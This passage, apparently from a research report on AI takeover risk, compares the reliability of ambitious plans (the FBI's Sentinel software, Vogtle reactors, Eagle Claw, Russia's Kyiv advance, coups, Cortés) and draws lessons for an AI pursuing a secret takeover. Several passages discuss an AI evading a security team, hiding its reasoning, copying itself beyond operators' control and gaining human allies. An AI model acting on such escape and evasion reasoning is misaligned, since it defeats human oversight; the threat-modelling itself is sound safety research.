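In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence and technology contractor, to write new software for its agents. After the attacks of 11 September, the Bureau expanded the job and asked for Virtual Case File, a full replacement for its case management system, by December 2003.

The Inspector General's audit of February 2005 found that the FBI had never settled its requirements and kept changing them while SAIC was writing the software. The managers in charge also kept changing. The contract set no firm milestones, no reviews at which the Bureau would decide whether to continue, and no penalties for lateness. SAIC delivered the software on time in December 2003, but the FBI found 17 faults it considered serious enough to prevent its use. The FBI tested a much reduced version in its New Orleans office, then abandoned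 the project in 2005.

Virtual Case File had few checkpoints. If SAIC misunderstood a requirement in 2001, agents might not notice until they saw the system two and a half years later, and by then a lot of other code could depend on the mistake. The FBI had also planned to move everyone to the new system at once, so it could not easily start by using only the parts that worked.

In March 2006, the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to deliver Sentinel in four phases by December 2009. The first phase went into use in 2007, but the second ran late and had so many problems that the FBI told Lockheed in 2010 to stop work on most of the rest. The Inspector General reported in October 2010 that the FBI had spent $405 million of a budget that had grown to $451 million, and had only two of the four phases. Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that finishing under the existing approach would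 take at least another $351 million and six years.

The FBI took over development itself. It planned to cut the number of contractors from about 220 to 40 and its own staff on the project from 30 to 12, and to finish within a year. It also adopted Agile development, a way of working in short cycles. The team kept a ranked list of everything the system still had to do. Every two weeks it took a few items from the top, built and tested them, and demonstrated the result. If something was wrong, it went back on the list, and the team had lost about two weeks of work.

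Even with this method, the team missed its deadline. In October 2011, the system went down twice during a trial with several hundred users. The FBI concluded that its old hardware could not handle the load and postponed the launch while it bought more hardware. All employees got access on 1 July 2012, about ten months later than the in-house team had planned and two and a half years later than Lockheed's original date.

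The reported cost stayed within $451 million, but the Inspector General pointed out that this figure excluded two years of running costs, at about $30 million a year, which the original budget had included. Sentinel's benefits also fell short. In a survey for the Inspector General's 2014 audit, most users thought the system had improved their work, but only 42% of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed.

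### Money, patience and testing

All four projects ran into serious trouble, and the same remedy would not have saved both of the abandoned ones. V.C. Summer's owners were no longer willing to pay for it. The FBI could have afforded to spend more on Virtual Case File, and it waited more than a year after delivery, but it had no reliable way to make the software work. Vogtle survived years of poor work because its owners kept paying and waiting. Sentinel had at most $46 million left in its budget when a small team rescued it by testing frequently.

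Both projects succeeded partly because they could finish late. Georgia had other power stations, and FBI agents could keep using their old system, so each month of delay was expensive or annoying but did not defeat the project's purpose. An AI that needed to act before a security team changed its passwords could fail altogether if it were a month late.

Vogtle also shows that a project can carry out thousands of inspections and learn very little from them. Safety rules require a minimum distance between certain electrical cables, and workers broke this rule about 600 times in the first new reactor. They installed the first of these cables in November 2019, but nobody formally reported the problem until December 2020. Roetger and Jacobs explain that inspectors carried out about 40,000 inspections between 2018 and 2020 and wrote only about 50 fault reports. Usually they told the workers what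 to change to pass. This fixed each fault but hid the pattern, so crews kept making the same mistake elsewhere.

The repairs took thousands of hours and drew hundreds of electricians away, which delayed the second reactor as well. One monitor estimated that a backlog of incomplete inspection paperwork also added several months and about $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

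A badly run test can even do harm. When the pool for used fuel leaked, testers filled it with water and pumped air beneath the floor, hoping bubbles would reveal the holes. They saw no bubbles, so the person in charge doubled the air pressure without proper approval, which bent the floor panels so badly that workers had to replace them.

At V.C. Summer, some of the most important findings never reached the people who could have acted on them. Bechtel's November 2015 draft included a schedule assessment warning that the reactors would be late. The final version, three months later, stated that it contained no such assessment, as Utility Dive reported. Federal courts later convicted several former executives in connection with fraud on the project. An AI working alone would be less exposed to the problem of findings not reaching decision-makers, although it could still misread its own results.

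### Had the finished projects simply learned more?

Another possible explanation for both pairs is that the managers of Vogtle and Sentinel had already seen what went wrong at V.C. Summer and with Virtual Case File. If so, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effects of money or testing, and an agent trying something for the first time should expect to do worse than Vogtle or Sentinel did.

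This explanation does not fit the reactors well. The two plants were under construction at the same time, with the same contractors and the same unfinished design. Work on the South Carolina plant stopped before the electrical work and testing that caused so much of Vogtle's later trouble, so Vogtle's builders could learn little from it about those stages. China had already built AP1000s with identical equipment on the nuclear side, but that equipment still performed relatively poorly in Vogtle's tests.

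Vogtle's managers sometimes failed to learn from information they already had. In 2017 Southern Nuclear listed cable spacing as a possible problem in its risk register, two years before workers installed the first cable incorrectly. In 2009, 2012 and 2021, federal inspectors cited the project for failing to correct known faults.

The Vogtle team learned more between its first new reactor and its second. After the paperwork backlog on the first, Southern Nuclear required staff on the second to sign off each piece of work as they completed it. The second reactor opened nine months after the first, instead of the planned year. This is only weak evidence of improvement, since both were about seven years late. V.C. Summer could provide a better test, because its new managers would start with Vogtle's experience and a finished design. In October 2026 the federal regulator renewed the AP1000's certification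 with changes based on lessons from earlier projects, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026).

Experience explains more of the FBI's success. The Bureau divided Sentinel into phases partly because Virtual Case File had gone so badly, and by 2010 it had spent nine years working out what its agents needed. The in-house team also inherited two completed phases. But the Bureau could already draw on the lessons of Virtual Case File in 2006, and Sentinel still stalled under Lockheed.

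The change in 2010 is therefore better evidence for short cycles than the contrast between the two systems, because the FBI kept the same project and goal. But the FBI changed its method, cut the team and took direct control all at once, so nobody can say how much each of these helped. Mitre may also have underestimated what Lockheed could have done.

The FBI took eleven years and spent about $620 million to get from the first contract to a working system. It could recover from a failed first attempt because the failure did not make the second one harder, which would seldom be true of a secret plan.

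## Military plans: the 1980 Iran hostage rescue and the 2022 advance on Kyiv

The FBI and Georgia Power had to deal with their own mistakes, but military planners also face people who will wreck the plan if they can. They often have to keep the plan secret to prevent this, which makes it harder to test.

Clausewitz's "friction" includes small troubles, such as bad weather and tired soldiers, that add up until even simple things become difficult in war. The later Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He planned the opening moves of his wars in great detail and expected commanders to improvise after that, so the popular version, "no plan survives contact with the enemy", misleadingly makes planning sound useless.

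### Eagle Claw: eight helicopters sent, six needed, five usable

In November 1979 Iranian radicals seized the US embassy in Tehran. The following April, with 53 Americans still captive, President Jimmy Carter approved Operation Eagle Claw, a rescue by a new army unit called Delta Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* (1999) sets out the plan, which needed two nights:

1. Eight helicopters fly more than 600 miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert. Six transport planes bring the fuel and 132 soldiers and support staff.
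2. The helicopters refuel, carry the rescue force to a hideout about 50 miles from Tehran, and hide nearby through the day.
3. The next night, the soldiers drive into the city in vehicles that agents have obtained, and free the hostages from the embassy and the foreign ministry.
4. The helicopters pick everyone up, with gunships overhead, and fly to an abandoned air base that other soldiers have seized.
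5. The force destroys its helicopters and leaves for Egypt in transport planes.

The mission never got beyond Desert One. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) contains the findings of an investigation by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway. About two hours after takeoff, a warning light in one helicopter indicated a possible crack in a rotor blade, so the crew landed and abandoned the aircraft. The others then flew into two clouds of suspended dust that the pilots did not expect. A second helicopter lost several important instruments in the dust and turned back. The remaining six reached Desert One 50 to 85 minutes late, and one of them had a hydraulic failure that nobody could repair there.

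That left five helicopters. The planners had decided that the mission needed at least six, so the commanders called it off, with Carter's agreement. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the refuelling planes and both caught fire, killing eight men.

Better information might have kept two of the three lost helicopters in the mission. Blades in this family of helicopters had cracked 31 times and caused three crashes, so pilots had learned to land quickly when the warning light came on. The crew of one helicopter did not know that the version they were flying had logged more than 38,000 hours without a cracked blade. The pilot of the other turned back about 25 minutes from clear air, and later told the reviewers that he would probably have kept going if he had known how close he was. One more usable helicopter would have allowed the mission to continue.

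The rescue might still have failed if it had continued. The schedule allowed eight hours of darkness for the helicopter flights, with one hour to spare, and delays from the dust had used up most or all of that hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers warned that carrying on so late could have led to something worse. They thought the overall plan had a good chance of success, but said the odds for the later steps were virtually impossible to estimate because the Iranians would have been fighting back by then.

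Iranian forces did nothing to cause the failure, and as far as the reviewers could tell, they did not know about the mission until the Americans had left. But the need to hide from them made the flight much harder, because the helicopters had to fly at night, close to the ground, in a small group and without using their radios.

### How much the spare helicopters helped

The requirement for six helicopters is less strict than that of the conjunctive plan described earlier, because any six would do. Suppose each helicopter has a 75% chance of staying usable, independently of the others. If the commanders send exactly six, all of them must stay usable, and the chance of that is 0.75^6, or 18%. If they send eight, the chance that at least six stay usable is 68%. With ten, it is 92%.

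Two spares therefore raise the chance by 50 percentage points, and two more raise it by another 24. Adding spares is often an easier way to make a plan reliable than improving each part. To reach 92% with only eight helicopters, the planners would have needed each one to have about an 87% chance of staying usable.

The calculation assumes that helicopters fail independently, but the dust hit all of them at once. Suppose instead that half of all nights are bad. Each helicopter has a 60% chance of staying usable on a bad night and a 90% chance on a good night, so the average is still 75%. The table gives the chance that at least six stay usable.

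| Helicopters sent | Independent failures | Good and bad nights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 29% |
| 8 | 68% | 64% |
| 10 | 92% | 82% |
| 12 | 99% | 92% |

If helicopters can fail from a shared cause, a mission needs twelve of them to have the same chance of success that ten would give if failures were independent. An AI that ran many copies of itself as spares would have the same problem, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Using different models or methods would protect better than adding copies.

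The 75% figure is only an illustration. On the night of the mission, five of the eight helicopters (62.5%) stayed usable, and at that rate eight would be enough only 37% of the time. The planners had studied 18 months of records for this type of helicopter and judged the risk of sending eight acceptable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers, who knew the outcome, thought that a planner free of other constraints would have asked for at least ten, and up to twelve based on peacetime records.

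Colonel Charles Beckwith, who commanded Delta Force, asked for ten helicopters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy answered that the carrier could store no more than eight on its hangar deck. The reviewers found that the ship could have taken a few more with little or no effect on its other work. The planners had also wanted to keep the force small, because more helicopters would be easier to notice.

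### What secrecy cost

Surprise was essential because the captors could have killed or moved the hostages if they had known a rescue was coming. The planners therefore told each group only what it needed for its own part. This kept the rescue secret until the force had left Iran, but it also removed many of the checkpoints at which someone might have found a fault.

The planners of the Iran rescue considered having a small group of outside experts criticise the plan but decided against it, so they reviewed their own work. As far as the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers could find, nobody ever issued a complete written plan. The whole force never rehearsed together. Two planes and four helicopters practised the refuelling in an American desert ten days before the mission, but the real site was much more crowded, dark and noisy. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was in charge there and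 questioned the order to abandon their aircraft.

The weather section of the plan contained a table showing how often dust occurred in each place and month, but the pilots said that nobody had warned them about it. The forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots and passed information through an intelligence officer. The planners also rejected a weather flight along the route because another aircraft might attract attention. During the mission, a transport plane flew through the dust ahead of the helicopters, but its crew's warning never reached them.

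Secrecy may have raised the number of helicopters the mission needed. Beckwith had planned to search up to six buildings, which required a large force. The day before the mission, an intelligence report placed all the hostages in one building. Nobody told Beckwith how reliable the source was, so he kept the force at full size. A smaller force might have been able to continue with five helicopters.

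The reviewers called secrecy their most controversial issue. They thought most of their suggested changes would not have given the mission away, but admitted that nobody could say at what point looser rules would have caused a leak. They also concluded that even all the changes together could not have guaranteed success. William Odom was blunter in a private note to Carter's national security adviser (*Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*). He had read the full classified report and thought it too critical of some of the security measures, but agreed that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse. He thought the evidence justified forced resignations at a very high level.

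An AI could avoid some of these problems. It would not need to keep secrets from itself, and it could criticise its own plan at length if nobody was reading its reasoning. But it could not easily rehearse against the security team it hoped to evade, because a practice attempt might set off the same alarms as a real one. If it worked through several copies or human helpers, every message between them could leave a record, so it would face a choice like the one between radio silence and sharing information.

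### Russia's ten-day plan for Ukraine

Russia's plan for invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was much bigger than the plan for the Iran rescue, but it involved the same conflict between secrecy and preparation. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the plan from captured orders and other Ukrainian military data. The study, written for the Royal United Services Institute in London, is unusually detailed but hard to check because much of the data is secret. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general who took part in the decisions it describes, and he and his colleagues present the work as testimony rather than scholarship.

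| Stage | What Russia planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | Deceive Ukraine about where the main attack would come | About half of Ukraine's manoeuvre forces stayed in Donbas, in the east |
| First days | Destroy air defences, seize key sites, and kill or capture Ukraine's leaders | Most mobile air defences survived, and so did the government |
| Day 10 | Start mopping up scattered Ukrainian units | Russian columns had stalled while Ukraine mobilised |
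| Day 37 | Occupation already under way | Russia gave up its advance on Kyiv |
| August 2022 | Annexation | The two armies were still fighting |

*The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), from CCW, an Oxford research centre on war, suggests that Russia intended to secure Kyiv in two days.

According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, the planners relied on four assumptions. They expected to move fast enough to make any foreign response irrelevant. They thought that removing Ukraine's leaders would free pro-Russian Ukrainians to speak up. They expected control of heating, electricity and money to keep everyone else compliant, because surveys by the FSB, Russia's security service, had described the population as largely apathetic about politics. And they believed their army could beat Ukraine's in battle.

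These assumptions depended on one another. If the government survived, it could organise resistance, which would slow the advance and give other countries time to send help. Nobody outside the small circle that drew up the plan seems to have looked for its flaws. The plan included no fallback and no points at which commanders would decide whether to change course. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider this a worse mistake than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society.

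### How the first failures spread

Even some deputy heads of branches in Russia's General Staff did not know about the invasion until days before it began, and most units got their orders no more than 24 hours ahead. This secrecy helped deceive Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence officers listened to the Russian troops in Belarus, north of Kyiv, and correctly concluded that they did not expect to go to war. That supported the officers' belief that the main attack would come in Donbas. As a result, the Russians outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1 on the main route to Kyiv.

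The Russian soldiers had not expected a war, so they had not prepared for one. They lacked ammunition, fuel, food and working communications, and some of their maps were so old that whole towns were missing. Many arrived in Ukrainian towns with their weapons unloaded. They had orders to reach a set place by a set time and to drive around any resistance, so they travelled by road in long columns. Units took the same roads, got mixed up and blocked the main junctions. When soldiers asked local people where they were, the locals reported them and Ukrainian artillery opened fire.

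Other parts of the plan failed at the same time. Russia landed airborne troops at Hostomel airfield, near Kyiv, but Ukrainian artillery and armoured vehicles drove off the first force. Russian special forces entered Kharkiv and waited for larger units that never reached them. Ukraine used the time to call up reservists, form battalions from military cadets and their teachers, and raise the Irpin River, turning it from a small stream into a serious obstacle.

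Russian commanders realised by the third day that the plan had gone badly wrong, but they struggled to correct it. Many units had not had time to exchange the keys for their encrypted radios, so they used open channels or took phones from local people. Most of the brigade and battalion radio traffic that the Ukrainians overheard in March was about where units were, and only 10–20% was about directing the fighting. Commanders needed to know their units' positions to repair the plan, but asking revealed those positions to Ukrainian artillery.

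An opponent can make it dangerous to seek feedback on a plan. The Eagle Claw crews stayed off the radio and lacked information they needed. The Russian forces advancing on Kyiv used their radios and gave themselves away. An AI that tested whether anyone had noticed it would run a similar risk, because the test might reveal it.

Russia's air force had better information than its army and adapted much faster, changing tactics from the third day. It flew from bases inside Russia, away from the confusion on the roads. The ground forces took weeks to correct their mistakes. They did not regain a clear picture of the battlefield until late March, when senior officers moved closer to the fighting. By then Ukrainian troops were pressing them from both sides.

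Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe that the plan could have worked if Russia had carried it out competently, and that it came much closer to success than most people realise.

### The advance that worked

In the south, the invasion went largely as planned at first. Russian troops advanced from Crimea and took Melitopol and Kherson within days, with very little fighting. Russia had taken Crimea quickly in 2014, in what CCW calls a coup de main, a sudden attack meant to succeed in one blow.

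The southern force belonged to the same army and followed the same overall plan, but it met far less resistance. Ukraine's national defence plan called for troops on the approach from Crimea, but no major units were there. When the Russians met serious resistance further west, at Mykolaiv, they tried to bypass it as ordered, spread themselves too thin and stalled. The ground north of Kyiv was much worse for an attack, so weaker resistance explains only part of the south's greater success. Still, the southern advance shows that a rigid and badly prepared plan can succeed if nobody is in position to stop it.

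Russian troops also did better where they expected a hard fight. Their commanders had assumed Mariupol would resist, and the soldiers knew they had to take the city. They lost many men in the first attacks, then reorganised into smaller assault groups and used heavy artillery and bombing to break up the defence.

### A failed plan and a defeated actor

Russia's original plan had failed by early April, but Russia still had most of its army. It moved the troops from Kyiv to the east and set a smaller goal, the capture of Donbas. In May it had 93 battalion-sized groups in action and another 53 recovering or in reserve. Ukraine was running short of ammunition, and by June the Russians were firing ten times as much artillery as the Ukrainians. They slowly gained ground again. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Russia had missed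 most of its objectives but was still trying to annex the parts of the east and south that it held.

The failure of Russia's ten-day plan led to a long war in which the people in the invasion's path were still in danger. Much of the destruction of Mariupol came after the tenth day. A quick Russian victory would also have brought horrors, including the killings that the FSB had prepared for.

Strong attackers may be especially likely to keep going, because they can withstand being wrong for longer. *How Initiators End Their Wars*, a statistical study of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, found support for the idea that stronger attackers are slower to revise their expectations about the outcome.

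The United States also persisted after Eagle Claw failed. The military prepared for a second rescue, and a planning paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian proposed that a permanent task force take over the job in November 1980. The military never attempted the second rescue. The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down* points out that the hostages eventually came home alive. The United States therefore achieved its goal even though both the plan and the mission had failed.

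How reassuring an AI's failed plan would be depends on what the AI had left. If its operators discovered the plan and could shut it down, it might not get another attempt. If it had already copied itself to computers they did not control, or still had money and human helpers, it could try something else, as Russia did. Discovery would at least put its opponents on guard, and Ukraine's mobilisation shows how much harder that can make the next attempt.

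### How often states win the wars they start

Eagle Claw and the advance on Kyiv are famous partly because they failed. *Is War Rational*, by Lindley and Schildkraut, covers a broader sample of 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Lindley and Schildkraut usually count a state as the initiator if it wanted to overturn the existing situation. If both sides wanted to, the initiator is the one that made the first major attack. To decide who won, they average the outcomes recorded in two standard databases.

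| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Whole period | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The figures depend on the definitions. Initiators won 61% of the 79 wars according to one database and 49% according to the other. If the initiator is defined as the state that took the first military action, Poland is listed in one of the databases as the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut tried four other combinations of definitions, which gave overall win rates from 46% to 62%, and all four showed a decline after 1900. The figure for the period since 1945 is the least certain, because changing the results of three of its 23 wars would move it by 13 percentage points.

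Other researchers have found higher rates. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that initiators won 42 of 58 wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72%. Wang and Ray looked only at wars involving great powers and found that initiators won 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth, a much smaller decline.

Researchers also disagree about what a loss means. Lindley and Schildkraut treat it as a sign that the initiator miscalculated, since states normally start wars to win them. But they acknowledge exceptions. Many historians think that Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting a military victory, hoping the war would force negotiations over lost territory.

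Even initiators with at least three times their opponents' military and economic resources won only 62% of their wars, compared with about 50% for the rest. Reiter and Stam studied wars from 1816 to 1982 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to win the wars they started. One explanation is that leaders who face voters and public debate choose their wars more carefully. If so, another drawback of secrecy is that it lets leaders start wars that open criticism might have stopped.

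Since 1945, two-thirds of states that started wars have failed to win them, while owners cancel only about one in eight to one in six ordinary software projects. Having an opponent probably explains much of the gap, though wars are also riskier to begin with.

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths makes these rates a poor guide to plans that depend on surprise. It excludes both conquests that meet almost no resistance, such as the seizure of Crimea, and small failures, such as Eagle Claw.

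## Seizing power: coups and the Spanish conquest of Mexico

Statistics on wars between states leave out coups, in which people inside a state try to take it over. A coup resembles an AI takeover more than most wars do, because a small group tries to take control of a whole society without first defeating its army. The Spanish conquest of Mexico had a similar aim on a larger scale. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and a huge army of local allies captured the Aztec capital.

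### How often coups succeed

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader. They left out popular uprisings, rebellions and foreign invasions. A coup counted as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup in which Soviet officials removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counted as a failure.

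"Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010: A New Dataset" (Powell and Thyne, 2011) checked 14 earlier lists against news reports and found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. By comparison, states won only a third of the wars they started after 1945.

Successful coups have become rarer. The 227 successes through 2010 average 3.7 a year. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, reports that a later version of the data contained 245 successes up to 2024. Unless revisions changed the earlier count, there have been only about 1.3 a year since 2010.

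The success rate may have risen, since 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. But if the true rate were still one half, 18 attempts would produce at least 12 successes about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a change. Powell and Thyne's latest update added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they announced that substantial revisions to the data would follow.

These figures cover only plots that led to an open attempt. Powell and Thyne excluded rumours and alleged plots because news coverage of them is unreliable and governments sometimes invent plots to justify a crackdown. They removed 167 supposed coups from the earlier lists because nobody had openly tried to take power. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a dataset from the University of Illinois, also records known conspiracies. Counting those lowers the success rate considerably.

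| Dataset | Period | Events | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, open attempts | 1950–2010 | 457 | 50% |
| Cline Center, open attempts | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 54% |
| Cline Center, including known conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 41% |

Plots that the conspirators quietly dropped appear in neither dataset. If two plots were dropped or discovered for every one that led to an attempt, only about one plot in six would put the plotters in power. But plotters who give up before anyone notices can wait for a better moment, and their caution probably helps explain why so many attempts succeed.

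### How soldiers' expectations decide a coup

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and his own data on 471 attempts. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that will be. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the more familiar ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

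Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. They backed the side they thought would win, partly to keep themselves and their soldiers safe. Officers also dislike firing on their own comrades, which helps explain why coups rarely involve much bloodshed.

Suppose ten commanders control the troops around a capital, and each mainly wants to end up on the winning side. The safe choice for each is to do what they expect the other nine to do. The same ten people, with the same weapons and opinions of the government, could therefore all support a coup or all stay loyal.

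This makes a coup very different from a plan in which several independent steps must all succeed. Suppose the plotters need all ten commanders. If each commander chooses independently with even odds, the coup succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If all ten respond to the same signal, which has an even chance of favouring the plotters, it succeeds half the time.

Plotters therefore try to make a coup look finished when it has barely begun. They seize the main broadcaster, announce that they are in control and claim the support of almost the whole military. A broadcast has an advantage over private phone calls because every officer who hears it knows that the others have probably heard it too. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a coup must above all appear inevitable, and that plotters also need to shut down any stations they are not using.

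The attempt in Niger failed within about a day. Soldiers took colleagues hostage at an air base in the capital, and state television went off the air for just over an hour (Ehigiator, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, 2026). The rebels outnumbered the presidential guard and were trying to rally units outside the city (ABC News, *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, 2026). But the government got its broadcaster back, and Russian troops gave the guard ground and air support to retake the base. Under Singh's theory, the rebels' main failure would be that they didn't persuade other units they were winning, but Russian firepower may have been enough to defeat them anyway.

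The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises several objections in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Turkey in 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster and a major private news channel, but their coup failed. In Ghana in 1967, plotters confused senior officers by controlling the flow of information, but loyal mid-ranking officers eventually arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz suggests that loyalty, or the government's popularity, may determine whether anyone believes the plotters' message.

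Singh answers that both the quality of the message and control of the studio matter. Hugo Chávez's attempted coup in Venezuela had wide support, and Singh blames its failure on a garbled message. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any failed coup will seem in hindsight to have had a poor message.

### Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés's campaign took much longer than a few hours and nearly collapsed more than once. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, describes it in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew very little about it. His expedition was illegal. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. As he marched inland, he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule.

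The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés warily in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and began to rule through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed on the coast to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard Moctezuma, defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors.

While Cortés was away, the men he left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and set off a revolt. He returned to the palace, and the Aztecs besieged him there. In mid-1520 the Spaniards fought their way out of the city at night and lost a large part of their force. Moctezuma was dead, so they had also lost the hostage on whom their power depended.

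The survivors found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and Cortés organised a general uprising from there. Smallpox spread through the country and killed people on both sides. A shipbuilder in the Spanish party had a small fleet built to fight on the lake around Tenochtitlan. When Cortés attacked again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell that August.

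Cortés's plan was unreliable. At least four events could have ended it: the first entry into the city, the battle with the other Spaniards, the night escape and the appeal to Tlaxcala for shelter. If he had a 70% chance of getting through each one, his chance of getting through all four was 24%.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue against people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it became more powerful than everyone else combined. Francisco Pizarro invaded the much larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor, and ruled through him and later puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

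Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar societies. For example, Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition, while the Incas had never heard what had happened to the Aztecs.

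In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo later described military takeover as a diplomatic process. An invader can win a small fight, gain allies, use them in a larger fight, and become the ruler whom people expect others to obey, without having to beat everyone at once. This resembles Singh's account of a coup, although Cortés took two years to change people's expectations and a coup takes a few hours.

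If the argument is right, an AI might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at forming alliances and exploiting conflicts among them to seize power. It would not need miraculous weapons or overwhelming resources at the start. Kokotajlo suggests that a takeover could look like a struggle between groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers.

### Disease, allies and survivorship

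Matthew Barnett, replying to AI Impacts, argued that the conquest succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed the Aztecs and Incas in huge numbers, while most Spaniards had some immunity. Barnett thought that such an epidemic would also wreck a society's ability to organise, so losing 40% of its population could reduce its strength by far more than 40%. If he is right, the conquest is better evidence of what pandemics can do than of what clever invaders can do.

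Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. To check his own claims, he read a long nineteenth-century history and published the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He found that Cortés had effectively ruled for several months before smallpox arrived, and concluded that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, possibly more than 50%.

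That range is easily compatible with Barnett's view. Cortés first took control of the capital without the help of smallpox, but then he lost it. The epidemic came before his lasting victory, so nobody can be sure he would have recovered without the disease.

If the Spaniards needed an enormous technological lead, the conquest is less worrying as a precedent for an AI with a small one. A military historian quoted in the discussion on AI Impacts said that Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of comparable Old World societies, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations alone would probably have been decisive. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He still ranks horses and steel highly, and thinks the ships on the lake may have been necessary.

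The local allies also weaken the idea that a tiny force conquered Mexico. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521. Drawing on books by the historian Matthew Restall and the political scientist J. C. Sharman, a critic in the discussion of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* argued that Cortés brought down a young and very unpopular empire with the help of its enemies. The critic also argued that the Spaniards took far longer to control most of the population. The Spaniards initially left many local rulers in place and relied on existing systems of tribute and labour.

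Kokotajlo accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He argues that the Spaniards conquered the empire by recruiting its enemies, and that they later broke their treaties and dominated these allies too. In his view, a society has lost once it has no realistic chance of removing the invader, even if the invader takes decades to establish full control. This seems the right test for an AI takeover, but it is hard to apply in advance. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want Spanish help in 1520 and could not easily have known what would follow.

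The sources may also be biased in Cortés's favour. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the people they conquered as childlike. Histories based on those accounts could easily exaggerate Spanish cunning, the part of the explanation on which Kokotajlo's argument most depends.

When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas without finding much, then died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only two successes, the success rate would be 14% to 25%. Kokotajlo argues that these failures are not evidence against him, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and Spaniards conquered both.

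His reply counters the charge that he picked two successes from dozens of attacks on similar empires, but it does not show that a typical expedition had good odds. Still, a low success rate offers little protection to the people under attack if new expeditions keep arriving.

### Seizing openings instead of following a long plan

Neither coups nor the conquest of Mexico required every step of a long plan to go right. Coup plotters may prepare for months, but they can wait for a good opportunity, and the open attempt is usually short. Cortés's campaign took two years, and he kept his goal while changing almost everything else, including his allies, his hostage and his route to power.

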